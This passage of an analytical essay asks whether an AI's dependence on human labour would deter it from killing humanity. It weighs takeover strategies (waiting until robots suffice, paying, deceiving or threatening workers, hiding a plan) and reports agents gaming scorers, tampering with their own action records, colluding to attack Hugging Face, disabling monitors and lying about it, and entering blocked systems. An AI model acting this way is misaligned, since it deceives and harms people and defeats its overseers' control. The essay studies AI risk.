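In the thought experiment, no humans survive. The RAND team thinks survivors are likely after most catastrophes, and a few people with hammers could destroy two robots and a solar panel. But the AI in the thought experiment also has no warning. An AI that had planned the catastrophe could have stored parts, prepared several sites and chosen when to act. Some people who think the AI could rebuild also expect it to shut down parts of the grid in a controlled way, while the sceptics expect everything to fail at once.

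No experiment has tested any stage of this process. It seems plausible that an AI could survive for some years at a prepared site with its own power if it can run on few chips and has capable robots. It is much more doubtful that it could fully rebuild chipmaking. Defenders of the scenario mostly agree that an AI would prefer not to try it. They think that with this fallback, killing everyone would be risky for the AI, while AI Impacts thinks it would almost certainly destroy the AI.

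### Waiting until people are unnecessary

An AI could avoid the risk of destroying itself by leaving people alive until it no longer needed them. A reader's reply to *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, an earlier essay on the same theme, describes how this might happen. The AI persuades people to build general-purpose robots, uses them to maintain itself and generate power, has them build a factory that makes more robots, and kills everyone once it can manage alone. AI Impacts allows for this, since its argument is about an AI that kills before securing its own supplies. The suicide argument is therefore much more relevant to when an AI might kill everyone than to whether it ever would.

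Critics of the RAND study argue that the team set the wrong test, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing the whole population. The Netherlands, a country of some nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. The critics' central point is that an AI could wait until it had control and then bring about extinction by any method and over any length of time, so the difficulty of killing eight billion people at once would offer little protection.

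The critics are right that RAND's test leaves out what they consider the main danger. The RAND team chose to study extinction and did not claim to cover lesser disasters. But the Dutch example makes taking control look too easy. The bombing came after several days of fighting, and Germany had an army ready to occupy the country. An AI would need robots or people to do the same, and it would have to keep the grid and the chip factories working while it waited.

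Waiting is also dangerous for the AI. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another if left unchecked, and that the new one might threaten the first. People might also discover the AI's plans and shut it down. A rational AI would compare the risk of attacking early with the risk of doing nothing, whereas AI Impacts treats an early attack as an unacceptable risk.

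Suppose an AI expects to become self-sufficient in ten years, and each year it waits carries a 5% chance that people or a rival will stop it. Its chance of lasting that long is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If it cared only about survival, it should strike early only if it thought its chance of killing everyone and then rebuilding from salvage was better than 60%. At a yearly risk of 20%, its chance of lasting ten years falls to about 11%, so striking early would need only a better than 11% chance of success. These numbers are invented, but with any others it would still be true that the more an AI expects to be stopped, the less its dependence on people restrains it.

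Good monitoring and a ready off switch complicate the suicide argument, because they make an AI less likely to survive until it no longer depends on people, which also makes waiting less attractive to it. The off switch still seems worth having, since an AI that attacked early would be weaker and more likely to fail. An AI could also try to reduce the danger to itself without killing anyone, by taking control and preventing people from building rivals.

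### AI systems that would not be deterred

An AI's dependence on people can deter it from destroying humanity only if it wants to survive and correctly judges what survival requires. According to AI Impacts, nobody can be sure of rebuilding the supply chain without testing each part of it, so an AI that felt sure would be relying on an untested prediction. If it killed everyone and then broke down a year later, its dependence on people would not have protected them. The danger grows with the number of capable systems, because one overconfident system strong enough to act alone could destroy humanity even if all the others were cautious.

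An AI might also not care whether it survives. The AI Impacts point that an AI without long-term goals has less reason to seize resources applies only to killing as a means to power, not to an AI whose goal is the killing itself or one that people have told to destroy humanity. The intention could come from a state, an organisation or a single person, and someone who wants humanity dead would not be deterred by losing the software. Even an AI with long-term goals would not need to survive if it wanted some lasting change in the world and could make it permanent before shutting down. RAND's requirement still applies to some of these cases, because the AI may have to keep running until it has finished. Vermeer adds that people could create an AI with all four abilities on the list, perhaps without meaning to.

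The RAND team did not think any of its three extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An AI that caused a disaster by mistake would be much more likely to leave survivors than one trying to kill everyone.

Even where the suicide argument holds, a planning AI would have a reason to keep the people it needs, such as engineers, alive and working, but no equally strong reason to spare everyone else. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee guessed that an AI directing people through earpieces would need tens of millions of them, roughly 1% of humanity or less. The AI might have to spare more than that, because the workers would need food, medicine and children who can replace them, and a mass killing would disrupt the economy that supplies all of this.

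## How AI could get people to do the work it needs

An AI's dependence on engineers restrains it only if the engineers would refuse to work for it. Governments and companies also depend on other people's labour, and they usually get it. Some critics of the dependence argument accept that machines cannot yet run a power grid or a chip factory alone, but think an AI could get people to keep running these facilities.

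Holden Karnofsky suggests in his Cold Takes essay that an openly hostile AI would first need somewhere safe to run, because people could switch off its servers. It could recruit human allies, give them valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and have them rent servers and buy property in their own names. The authorities would struggle to detect this because the property would officially belong to people. The AI might also threaten political leaders and company bosses, or strike a deal with a government.

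Joseph Carlsmith (2022) is more cautious in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He thinks it far from certain that an AI that sought power would get it, and he counts the need for human labour among the obstacles. Automation would reduce this obstacle, since an AI could take over automated factories, vehicles and grids more easily than ones that need workers. Carlsmith thinks much more infrastructure may be automated by the time such systems exist. The AI would still have to get people to run the rest.

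### Pay, persuasion, deception, threats and support

The simplest method is to pay people. Grid crews and chip engineers already work for wages, often for owners they have never met, and an AI with money could employ them through an ordinary company. It might earn the money by investing or selling useful services, or steal it. Carlsmith adds that some people will do illegal work for pay. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, points out that anyone with a remote job can use the income to hire people in cities they will never visit. The reader expects extreme economic pressure against any rule that stops AI from spending money.

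Money is useful because shops, banks and courts accept it, so an AI that had openly overthrown a government would have to keep the economy going or pay its workers in food, electricity and medicine.

AI systems could persuade people with a moral appeal, such as the claim that AI systems deserve rights, or with a promise. Karnofsky imagines AI systems sincerely telling people that AI systems will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better. Such a promise is worth little while the AI is weak and becomes more convincing as the AI gains power, but that is also when the AI has the least reason to keep it.

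An AI that deceives people doesn't have to persuade them to help it. Carlsmith mentions shell companies and impersonating humans. Another reader of Understanding AI gives the example of an Amazon warehouse, where workers pick and pack items as a computer directs. If a hostile AI took over the computer, it could send goods wherever it liked without the workers noticing anything unusual.

Threats probably work best on a few important people, such as an executive with something to hide. Forcing millions of people to work is harder, because someone has to watch and punish them. An AI without robots would need even more people to do the punishing. A threatened engineer can also work slowly or damage equipment in ways that are hard to spot.

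Finally, some people might help willingly because they think an AI would govern better than politicians, or because they want to be on the winning side. Carlsmith thinks AI systems might at some point operate in the open, with human support or at least tolerance. He also notes that an AI could gain most of its power peacefully, by providing goods and services that people want to buy.

Lee was not persuaded by Karnofsky's essay. In a comment on Understanding AI, he imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers, and asks how it would build an army. He argues that a large factory would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the boss. Skilled workers would realise they were making killer robots, and some would tell the government. A remote island would first need ports and an airport, which might take years, and the US government would notice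 the deliveries. Small secret workshops could produce small arms but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. Lee concedes that a superintelligent AI might think of something he has not.

Lee's objection is a good answer to the plan for a secret army, but the dependence argument is mainly about maintenance, which looks innocent. A technician who replaces a pump in a data centre does the same job whether or not the AI running there is obedient. An AI could therefore have most of its upkeep done by people going to work as usual. The objection applies once the AI asks for something strange, or once everyone knows it is in charge.

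### Rulers who depend on their subjects

Human rulers also need other people to grow food, collect taxes and supply electricity, and some have fallen when those people stopped cooperating. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin with several thousand troops. Civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, a general strike stopped the trains and cut off the city's electricity, and the coup collapsed within days.

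In other cases, rulers have depended for generations on the people they ruled without this freeing anyone. Britain could govern about 300 million people in India with roughly a thousand senior civil servants because hundreds of thousands of Indians served in its army, police and offices for pay. Someone who stops work alone loses their wages or goes to prison, with little effect on the ruler. The ruler is in danger only if many people stop at once. In Berlin, trade unions and an elected government called on people to strike, and Kapp had not had time to break up either.

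An AI would be better placed than a dictator in some ways. A dictator relies on officers and informers who may change sides, whereas an AI could do much of the watching itself, and Carlsmith thinks copies of one system might coordinate far better than groups of people. But Kapp began with soldiers who obeyed him, which an AI might not have, and people could stop an AI by cutting off its electricity.

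### People with cameras and earpieces

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people an AI would need if it directed them through cameras and earpieces. Cotra imagined thousands of unskilled workers alongside millions of robots. The people would do the work the robots didn't, as in a nearly automatic factory where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee thought the AI would need tens of millions of people, and he doubted they would put up with it, though this was partly a hope.

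The earpieces would weaken human leverage. A chip engineer is hard to replace because of what they know. If the AI has that knowledge and supplies every instruction, almost anyone with working hands can take over from a worker who refuses.

Lee's doubt that people would comply is much stronger if the AI needs his forty million workers than if it needs Cotra's five thousand. Five thousand is less than one in a million of the world's population, and an AI could surely find that many people who were willing, desperate or frightened enough. Forty million is about the population of Canada. The AI could not choose only enthusiasts if it needed someone at each mine and on each stretch of power line, and such a large workforce could organise. However, Cotra's number assumes a great many capable robots, so it describes a later world than Lee's.

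### How many people can keep a secret

The number of helpers matters even more if they know about a plan that has to stay secret. If each of n helpers independently has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, it stays secret with probability 0.99^n. That is 37% for 100 helpers, 0.004% for 1,000, and effectively zero for Lee's tens of millions.

The result depends heavily on the 1%, which is an invented figure. If each helper had only a 0.1% chance of exposing the plan, there would be a 37% chance that none of 1,000 helpers exposed it. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) looked at three real secrets that eventually came out, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance programme. Its lowest estimate of the chance of exposure was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, 1,000 people would have a 96% chance of keeping a secret for ten years.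 However, the estimate for the surveillance programme counted the agency's whole staff, many of whom may not have known the secret, so the rate for people who did know was probably higher.

The simple calculation leaves out time and the people who refuse to help, both of which would make secrecy harder. If the 1% is a yearly risk, 100 helpers have the same 0.004% chance of keeping the secret for ten years as 1,000 helpers have of keeping it for one. If one person in ten agreed to help, the AI would have to approach 1,000 people to find 100 helpers, and the 900 who refused would have less reason to keep quiet than those who joined.

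Assuming that each helper's risk of talking is independent is a strong assumption, and dropping it can greatly change the answer. An AI would probably choose all its helpers in the same way, so they might be reliable or unreliable as a group. Suppose its method is equally likely to find only people who never talk or only people who each have a 2% risk of talking. The average risk is still 1%, but the chance that 1,000 helpers all keep the secret rises from 0.004% to about 50%, because it depends almost entirely on whether the method works. The AI could not know this in advance, so it would be taking a large gamble. It could reduce the damage from a leak by telling each helper only a small part of the plan.

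Exposing an AI's plan doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it, either. A warehouse worker who reported that an AI was plotting against humanity might have trouble getting anyone to take the report seriously.

Workers who do not know about the plan do not count in this calculation, because they cannot reveal it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. Soviet spies found out, but the public learned of the project only after the bombing of Hiroshima. Unwitting workers may still notice something odd, as Lee expects of people building killer robots, but this is much less likely if the work is ordinary repair.

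The secrecy calculation doesn't apply to openly paid workers either, because there is nothing to hide. If an AI has already taken control and everyone knows it, its access to labor depends on how many people refuse to work. If people have voluntarily given an AI control of a company, the employees may see no reason to refuse. The difficulty of keeping a secret is therefore a real obstacle to a conspiracy of thousands, but it has very little bearing on the far larger number of people who keep AI running today.

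### Whether AI can persuade and hire people

The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, listed capability, tendency and opportunity as the conditions for loss of control. It judged that AI systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, including working without supervision. Models had also become more likely to tell a test from real use, which makes dangerous abilities harder to find.

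Persuasion is one of the abilities researchers have measured best. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that discussing conspiracy theories with a chatbot reduced belief in them by about 20% on average among 2,190 believers, and the effect had not faded two months later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Extra training made some models up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring the arguments to each person made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

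*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) describes a third experiment, which compared AI persuaders with humans who could earn a bonus for persuading. In an online quiz with 1,242 people, the AI persuaded quiz takers more often than the humans did, whether it was arguing for the right answer or the wrong one.

These experiments were large and careful, and the models they tested are now well behind the best. But the experiments measured opinions and quiz answers. Changing someone's view of a tax is very different from getting them to repair a power line for an AI that has seized control, and no experiment has come close to testing that. An AI might not need a large average effect if it could look for the few people most open to persuasion, although every failed attempt would increase the risk of exposure.

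Hiring people for ordinary jobs is much easier. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2023, outside evaluators let it use TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get help with something it could not do itself. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker helped. The test showed that a model could deceive a worker, but because the evaluators set it up and assisted the model, it did not show that a model would hire someone unprompted.

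In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in 2025, its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's office and could pay people from a partner firm to restock the shelves. The hired labour worked out, but the shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman began offering people's labour directly to AI agents. Reece Rogers, who signed up to report on the site for *Wired*, found that the jobs mostly involved publicising AI start-ups.

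In all these cases, someone had given the AI permission to find workers. The cases show that lacking a body does little to stop an AI from getting an errand done, but they don't show that people would work for an AI against their own interests.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Some evidence about the tendency of AI systems to act against human control comes from incidents at OpenAI. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of agents doing things it had not authorised. Most dated from May or June.

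The most serious case took place in July, while OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit security flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had started communicating although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some acted as recruiters. When an agent had nearly used up its allowance, they pressured it to risk its own task for the group.

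Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. At least 20% of the agents the investigators studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to trick the automated scorer, never people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the attack could not have improved their scores, because the scorer did not run the check they were trying to get around.

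At one point an agent proposed sending a polite email to a dataset's owner to ask for access, and invited the others to agree or object. The recorded reply rejected the idea as social engineering, meaning manipulating people to get past security. Some agents refused to join the attack at all. One exchange proves little, but agents in a group breaking into a company's servers were at least hesitant about involving a person.

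The attack shows extreme persistence and a willingness to deceive a machine, but not hostility to people. The same seems true of the Australian Medicare breach in June. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it got into non-public parts of the Medicare statistics portal, despite repeated blocks. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. It also wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page.

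Forlini describes two similar cases. One model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had refused it access. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it. Both models questioned in their written reasoning whether they were acting ethically or had permission, and then went ahead. The second decided the money was "effectively abandoned".

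Over-persistence of this kind is still relevant to human labour, because an agent that spends a stranger's money to finish a task might also hire people under a false name to finish one, even if it has no wish to rule them.

Two cases from October are harder to interpret. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one agent switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app and may have taken that instruction too literally. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. It may have removed the monitor carelessly and then given a false report, or it may have deliberately evaded monitoring and then lied. OpenAI said it could not yet tell whether the agents were following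 instructions overzealously or tending to evade monitoring.

In October, an automated grader at OpenAI also tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings, as Forlini notes. The reports are evidence of deception, but the motive is unclear. None of the cases described here clearly shows an AI system trying to take power from people.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, writes that it felt to her "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months. They could bring newer models into the operation and weaken the company's monitoring while the company handed them more and more of its work. A commenter on her essay suggests a simpler explanation, that the system was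 trying very hard to complete its task and found that communicating and hiding information helped.

The commenter's reading fits the July evidence better, since the agents were so focused on the scorer. But Cotra's scenario doesn't require them to have wanted power then. It is also the scenario in which the AI could most easily get human labour. Technicians would keep repairing the servers and managers would keep buying chips, because they would believe the AI was still working for the company.

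People were slow to notice several of these incidents. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not learn how significant this was. OpenAI learned of three of the June cases only in August or September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a disused German wiki, an episode the company had not made public. Lee's argument that workers would get suspicious and tell someone depends on people being able to see what is going on. Construction workers usually can, but much of what AI agents do passes through systems that nobody monitors in real time.

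OpenAI also has evidence that safeguards help. The agents in the July tests ran without protections that the company uses in its public products. In a later test, the standard ChatGPT software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to break into other systems more than 100-fold. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have triggered an alert more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. After the attack, the company paused part of its training and put more computing power into monitoring.

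Carlsmith expected this pattern, in which early failures alarm people and lead them to correct the systems. He also warned that penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect, and that more capable systems will be better at predicting when they would be caught. If OpenAI reports fewer incidents in 2027, it will have to work out whether its agents are behaving better or hiding more of their misbehaviour.

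## Replacing people with robots and automated factories

An AI that could run its own power stations and factories would not have to pay, deceive or threaten people to do that work. Machines cannot yet replace the people who keep AI running. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee agree on this, but they disagree by decades about how long it will remain true.

### What self-sufficiency requires

In January 2026, Cotra defined self-sufficient AI as AI that could keep copying itself indefinitely without people, which requires much more than staying switched on. At first the systems might fit more copies onto the same chips by making their software more efficient. Once those efficiency gains ran out, they would need new chips, buildings and power stations. Over longer periods they would also have to deal with scarce materials, pollution from their own industry and geomagnetic storms, which can damage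 power grids.

Cotra's definition depends on how AI is deployed as well as what it can do. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots while the owners still left the job to people. If everyone then died, the AI could struggle to build enough robots in time to save the grid. Cotra counts this dependence on deployment as a strength because she expects little delay between ability and use. The AI industry is lightly regulated and already automates as much of its own research as it can, so she doubts that rules, habits or physical bottlenecks would delay it by more than a couple of years. If suppliers were slow to automate, AI companies could take over the work themselves. This is more plausible for chip designers than for mines and electricity companies, which mostly have other owners and their own regulators.

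People could also delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep their bargaining power. Yamakawa (2024) suggests this in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, but warns that it could entrench a conflict between people and AI.

Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are everywhere, and people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, but nobody knows how replaceable those people are. AI could stop needing human workers during that period without anyone noticing.

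### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist by early 2036 and might exist within five years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it will never exist.

In her debate with Lee, Cotra said her forecast depends on two trends continuing together. Companies are trying to automate physical and software work at the same time, and she expects AI to become much more intelligent overall. A sufficiently intelligent system could get useful work out of mediocre robots and teach itself tasks it wasn't trained for.

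Lee bases his forecast on years of reporting on robots that took longer than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's wheeled robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of engineering work, the human labour needed for maintenance, and thin profits. His other example is self-driving cars. A decade ago Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. The cars now work, but Waymo still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to run them.

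A machine that relieved a shortage of AI chips would earn its owner far more than one that delivers food, so Starship may be a poor guide to automating chip factories. It could be a better guide to automating the mines and telephone lines that AI also relies on, where replacing the last worker would bring only a modest profit.

Yamakawa's estimate is even longer than Lee's. He listed 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, from self-repair to resource acquisition, and concluded that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current levels of technology. But he rated their difficulty by asking language models to score each one from 1 to 5. The result mostly reflects what 2024 models had learned from their training data, so it deserves little weight next to evidence about actual robots.

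### Hands and brains

Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because their software is poor. Lee attributes more of the problem to their bodies, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Dancing looks harder but is easier for a robot, because it is mostly a matter of physics. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up* describes Unitree's robots performing martial arts at China's Spring Festival Gala in February 2026. If Lee is right, such displays are weak evidence that robots could repair a pump.

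The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the billions investors are spending on training will not make today's humanoids dexterous. As Clara Collier summarised his argument in the debate, robots lack sensors that can record what human touch detects, so there is no suitable data to train them on. One reply is that robots can sense the world differently. Self-driving cars, for example, see less well than people in some respects but make up for it with laser and radar measurements.

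Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks the bottleneck is control rather than hardware. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) notes that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If a person can do a job through a crude gripper, the gripper is good enough and the missing part is control. Binder adds that factories could redesign their tools to fit robots, and Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs.

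Binder's examples are persuasive about what is possible but much less so about cost. He notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present.

Recent progress in controlling robots supports Cotra and Binder. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, in September 2026, and people soon used it to control a cheap robot arm, slicing cucumbers and painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that it briefly ranked above specialised robotics models on one benchmark. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports results from the robotics company XDOF, which tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 41.2% two months later. GPT-6.2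 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. The test had stayed the same, so the improvement presumably came from better software.

A success rate of 41% is still far too low for unattended work. A robot that had to do ten such tasks in a row, without retrying any, would finish the job about once in 7,000 attempts. At 99% per task it would finish 90% of the time, which is why Lee cares so much about the last few percentage points. Speed is also a problem. Williams found that GPT-6 Astra paused for seconds at a time between movements, and the model is too large to run on board a robot. In tests by Anthropic, models that controlled a robot's movements directly completed the full task between 0 and 5.5% of the time, though they did better with ready-made robot-control software.

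The failures of humanoids at work also suggest that their intelligence limits them. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial in November in which the manufacturer AgiBot put six humanoids to work in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. They handled 1,730 tasks, and four finished the shift. Of the other two, one could not stock shelves, and the other walked out of the store after meeting a full rubbish bin it could not get around. *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that people still work faster than humanoids in car manufacturing.

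### Repair

Even a dexterous, intelligent robot would be of limited use if it kept breaking down. A human body can work for decades with food and rest. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, so it has to go back to the factory.

Suppose each robot breaks down after seven days of work and takes another robot two days to repair. Repairs then use 2/7, or 29%, of all robot labour. If the broken robot is also idle during the repair, only five of every nine robot-days are left for other work. Repairs would take about 0.5% of the labour if each robot broke down once a year, and all of it if each broke down after every two days of work.

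An AI with robots to spare could tolerate the 29%, but a company probably could not. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. This would give companies a strong incentive to buy robots, provided the robots work as fast as people and keep working. A robot that broke beyond repair after a week would have saved its owner only about $5,000. Companies are therefore unlikely to build the millions of robots that an AI would later need unless the robots last long enough to make money.

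Manufacturers know that durability is a weakness of humanoid robots. According to Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), which summarises an article in The Economist, poor durability and high cost are holding humanoids back. Reflex Robotics is aiming for joints that last 20 million bends. A joint that bent every three seconds, day and night, would reach that number in just under two years. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot describes prototypes, mass production and long-term maintenance as separate challenges.

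Public trials are too short to settle the question of self-sufficiency. In the same week as the convenience-store test, Xiaomi reported that two humanoids had sorted parts in a factory for eight hours without malfunctioning, but the company would not say how many parts they sorted. Neely advises anyone buying robots to ask for a record of how often they stop, what they do then and who notices. Such a record would also help to answer the question of self-sufficiency.

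### The last one per cent

Repairs use spare parts, which people or machines have to make. The share of its own parts that a system can make is called its closure, and even a very high closure may not be enough. If a robot contains 1,000 kinds of part and an automated factory can make 990 of them, production stops when the stock of the other ten runs out.

A stockpile of the missing parts would postpone this. If those parts make up 1% of each robot's weight, a stockpile weighing as much as all the existing robots would be enough to build 100 times as many, which is between six and seven doublings. High closure would therefore greatly benefit an AI that had stockpiled parts, but the AI would still have to learn to make them before they ran out.

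In 1980 a NASA study outlined a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself. Its designers expected to keep importing a small share of the parts from Earth, mainly light, intricate ones such as electronics. This would suit a lunar factory because light parts are cheap to send, but not an AI trying to replace people, because it runs on electronics.

An automated factory can lack robots for some tasks, just as it can lack some parts. Lee expects people and robots to keep making each other more useful for a long time, because the cheapest arrangement for most jobs is a simple robot bolted to the floor and a person who brings it boxes and repairs it. Improving the robot then lets the company produce more, but the person is still needed. Cotra agrees that specialised machines took over the easy tasks first, but she expects general-purpose robots to take over the hard ones at roughly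 the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, all the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This is a good argument about growth, but it assumes that the workers are alive and willing. If they all died or walked out, everything that depended on their task would stop, so the loss could be much more than 5% of production. An automated economy could therefore grow explosively for years while people kept the power to halt it.

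A lights-out factory is one that runs with nobody in it. *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) lists AI, digital twins (working simulations of a factory) and better cybersecurity among the requirements. The Japanese company Fanuc has long had robots that build other robots for up to 30 days without supervision, though suppliers deliver the parts and people do the maintenance. Automation is also advanced in modern chip factories, where vehicles on overhead rails carry silicon wafers from machine to machine. Neither Cotra nor Lee had figures for how much work chip factories still leave to people. But if Lee is right that people are there largely because the machines sometimes need fixing, the remaining work is mostly repairing some of the most complicated machines in the world, and a robot that can sort parts for eight hours is not close to doing that.

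### How many robots, and how soon

Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double their output every year. After n years they will have made 10,000 × (2^n − 1) robots, which comes to about 20 million after eleven years. That total is within the range of Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, although a robot may do more or less work than a person.

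Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 at over 22,000 and projected more than 50,000 for the whole year. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), using the same firm's data, reports that the total had passed 38,000 by the end of September. Companies installed about 16,000 in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, so the projection for 2026 is roughly triple the previous year's figure.

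Other counts for the first half of 2026 differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one of 19,100 worldwide and another of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes an industry report that puts the Chinese figure above 40,000. If output doubles every year, a twofold error in the starting figure moves every later date by only one year.

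The growth rate matters much more. The following table counts every robot made since the first year and assumes that none wears out. In the 79% row, annual shipments grow fast enough to rise from 50,000 in 2026 to 510,000 in 2030, the level that the market research firm IDC (2026) expects them to pass.

| Output in first year | Growth each year | Total passes 20 million in | Total after eleven years |
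|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | doubles | year 11 | 20 million |
| 50,000 | rises 50% | year 14 | 9 million |
| 50,000 | rises 79% | year 10 | 38 million |
| 50,000 | doubles | year 9 | 102 million |
| 50,000 | triples | year 7 | 4.4 billion |

If 2026 is the first year and output doubles every year, the total would pass 20 million robots in 2034. If output triples every year, the total would pass 20 million in 2032, but tripling is unlikely to last for eleven years because there would then be more than one robot for every two people alive today.

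Robots do wear out. If each one lasted a year, only those made during the ninth year would be working at the end of it, about 13 million instead of 26 million. While output is doubling, a one-year lifetime sets the number of working robots back by only about a year. If each robot lasted a week, only about 250,000 would be working at any one time. Short lifetimes reduce the number of working robots most when they are much shorter than the time it takes output to double. They also matter more once growth slows, because manufacturers then have to maintain a huge output just to replace robots that break.

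The figures also include robots that do little useful work. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research and collecting data to train other robots. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%. If only that 18% counts, 2026 output is about 9,000, which is close to the original 10,000 and again implies an eleven-year wait. Whether the rest should count depends on what limits them. Better software could let an entertainment robot do useful work, but not if its hands or joints aren't good enough.

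Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. If output doubled every year from 50,000, the total would pass 100 million in 2036 and a billion in 2040, 10 and 14 years from now. So Lee's view of how fast manufacturing can grow is close to Cotra's. She pointed out to him that they disagree about whether today's robots are good enough for the growth to have started. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production is growing, but he doesn't think anyone can predict progress on repairs in the same way.

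### How fast an automated industry could grow

Cotra and Lee disagree about reaching the point where AI can do the work people do at a competitive price, including physical work through robots. Binder assumes that point has been reached and estimates how fast industry could then expand. He takes the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and applies John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it makes all its own inputs. He finds that output could double in about a year, or in well under two years if he allows for the time it takes to build things.

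Today's economy grows far more slowly than an automated one could because new factories need people to staff them. It consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. If factories could make their own workers, owners could reinvest nearly everything. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years.

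The first few years would be slower, because hardly any of the robots exist and the machine tools to make them are scarce. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

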